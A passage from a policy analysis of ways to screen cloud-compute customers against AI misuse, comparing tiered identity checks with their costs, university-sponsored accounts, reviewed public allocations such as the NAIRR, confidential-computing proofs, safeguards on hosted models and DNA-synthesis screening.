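| Safeguards on models | Yes for hosted models, weak for downloaded ones | Little, if the customer trains the model | Can limit users but not the developer |
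| Controls on dangerous materials | No | Yes, before anyone makes the pathogen | Only for harms that need those materials |

#### Tiered checks

Egan and Heim suggest combining light checks for all cloud customers with full checks for those above a compute threshold. If the provider with 50,000 customers spent $39 on each of the smaller ones and $4,500 on each of the 200 largest, it would pay:

49,800 × $39 + 200 × $4,500 ≈ $2.8 million

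Giving every customer the full check would cost $225 million. The lightest tier could be even cheaper if it relied on the contact and payment details that providers already collect.

Egan and Heim expect most customers to be far below or far above the threshold, which would leave few difficult cases. But a customer training a dangerous biological model might need only 368 GPUs for eight days, using about 1% of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A middle tier for anyone who rents more than, say, 250 GPUs at once would cover this customer. It would also cover the start-up, but the check would come at the beginning of the rental, when it would disrupt the start-up's work least.

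Customers could split their orders to stay in a lower tier, as some bank customers did after American banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The US made this a crime, known as "structuring". A similar offence for compute would discourage companies that have something to lose, but probably not a group that already pays with stolen cards.

#### Sponsored accounts

A university could open one large account and give its students access. The provider would check the university once, and the university would keep a record of who used which GPUs. The university has already verified its students' identities, so a foreign student would not have to send a passport to a cloud company. It could also limit each student to eight GPUs and end access at graduation.

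This would suit the graduate student in the table very well, and start-up incubators and research funders could sponsor small companies in the same way. Independent researchers would still need another way to get access. A sponsor takes on some of the provider's work, and a poor university may not have the staff to manage accounts or investigate complaints. Criminals could steal a student's password, although the cap on GPUs would limit the damage.

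#### Reviewed public allocations

Public programmes such as the NAIRR review both the applicant and the project, so a criminal group would have little reason to apply for a few GPUs when it could rent them anonymously.

Review is too slow and labour-intensive to replace commercial rental. The roughly 360 teams the NAIRR accepts each year would be less than 1% of the 50,000 customers in the example. To catch dangerous biology, some NAIRR reviewers would also need relevant expertise and clear instructions to look for it.

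#### Proofs through confidential computing

If a start-up could use confidential computing to prove that it had run a required safety test, it would not have to show its model to a cloud provider that competes with it. This would address the provider's conflict of interest better than the provider's promise not to look at the model. It would do little to stop small fraudulent jobs unless providers refused every customer who couldn't supply such proof, which would also shut out students with older or simpler hardware.

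The necessary technology won't be ready soon. Ansari cites an estimate that a related technology, tamper-resistant chips that count their own operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, the chips would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and late 2034.

#### Safeguards on models

A company that hosts a model can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who make them. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari examines 20 ways to govern the use of models and finds that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. Honest users rarely notice these safeguards, so they restrict access less than identity checks do. But monitoring individual requests can intrude more on privacy than monitoring how much compute a customer uses, because it reveals more about the person.

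These safeguards work only if a cooperative company runs the model. A criminal group running an open-weight model on a rented node can switch them off. Filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, can help, but only if the developer does so before release.

#### Controls on dangerous materials

For some harms, a later step is easier to control than the computing. Someone who uses AI to design a pathogen still has to make it. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can compare orders with the sequences of known pathogens and check who is buying. These checks work whether the customer designed the sequence on a rented H100, on a gaming card or without AI. They fail if the buyer finds a seller that doesn't check, or if the screening software doesn't recognise a new design as dangerous.

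Fraud and hacking need no such materials, but banks can delay suspicious payments, and software companies can fix flaws before attackers use them. Goemans and colleagues recommend strengthening society's resilience alongside controls on models and cloud services. For harms that need little compute, Egan and Heim also rely on other safeguards, such as cooperation between government and industry against hackers. With these measures, the graduate student could keep renting eight GPUs without a passport check, but the bank's customers might wait longer for their payments.
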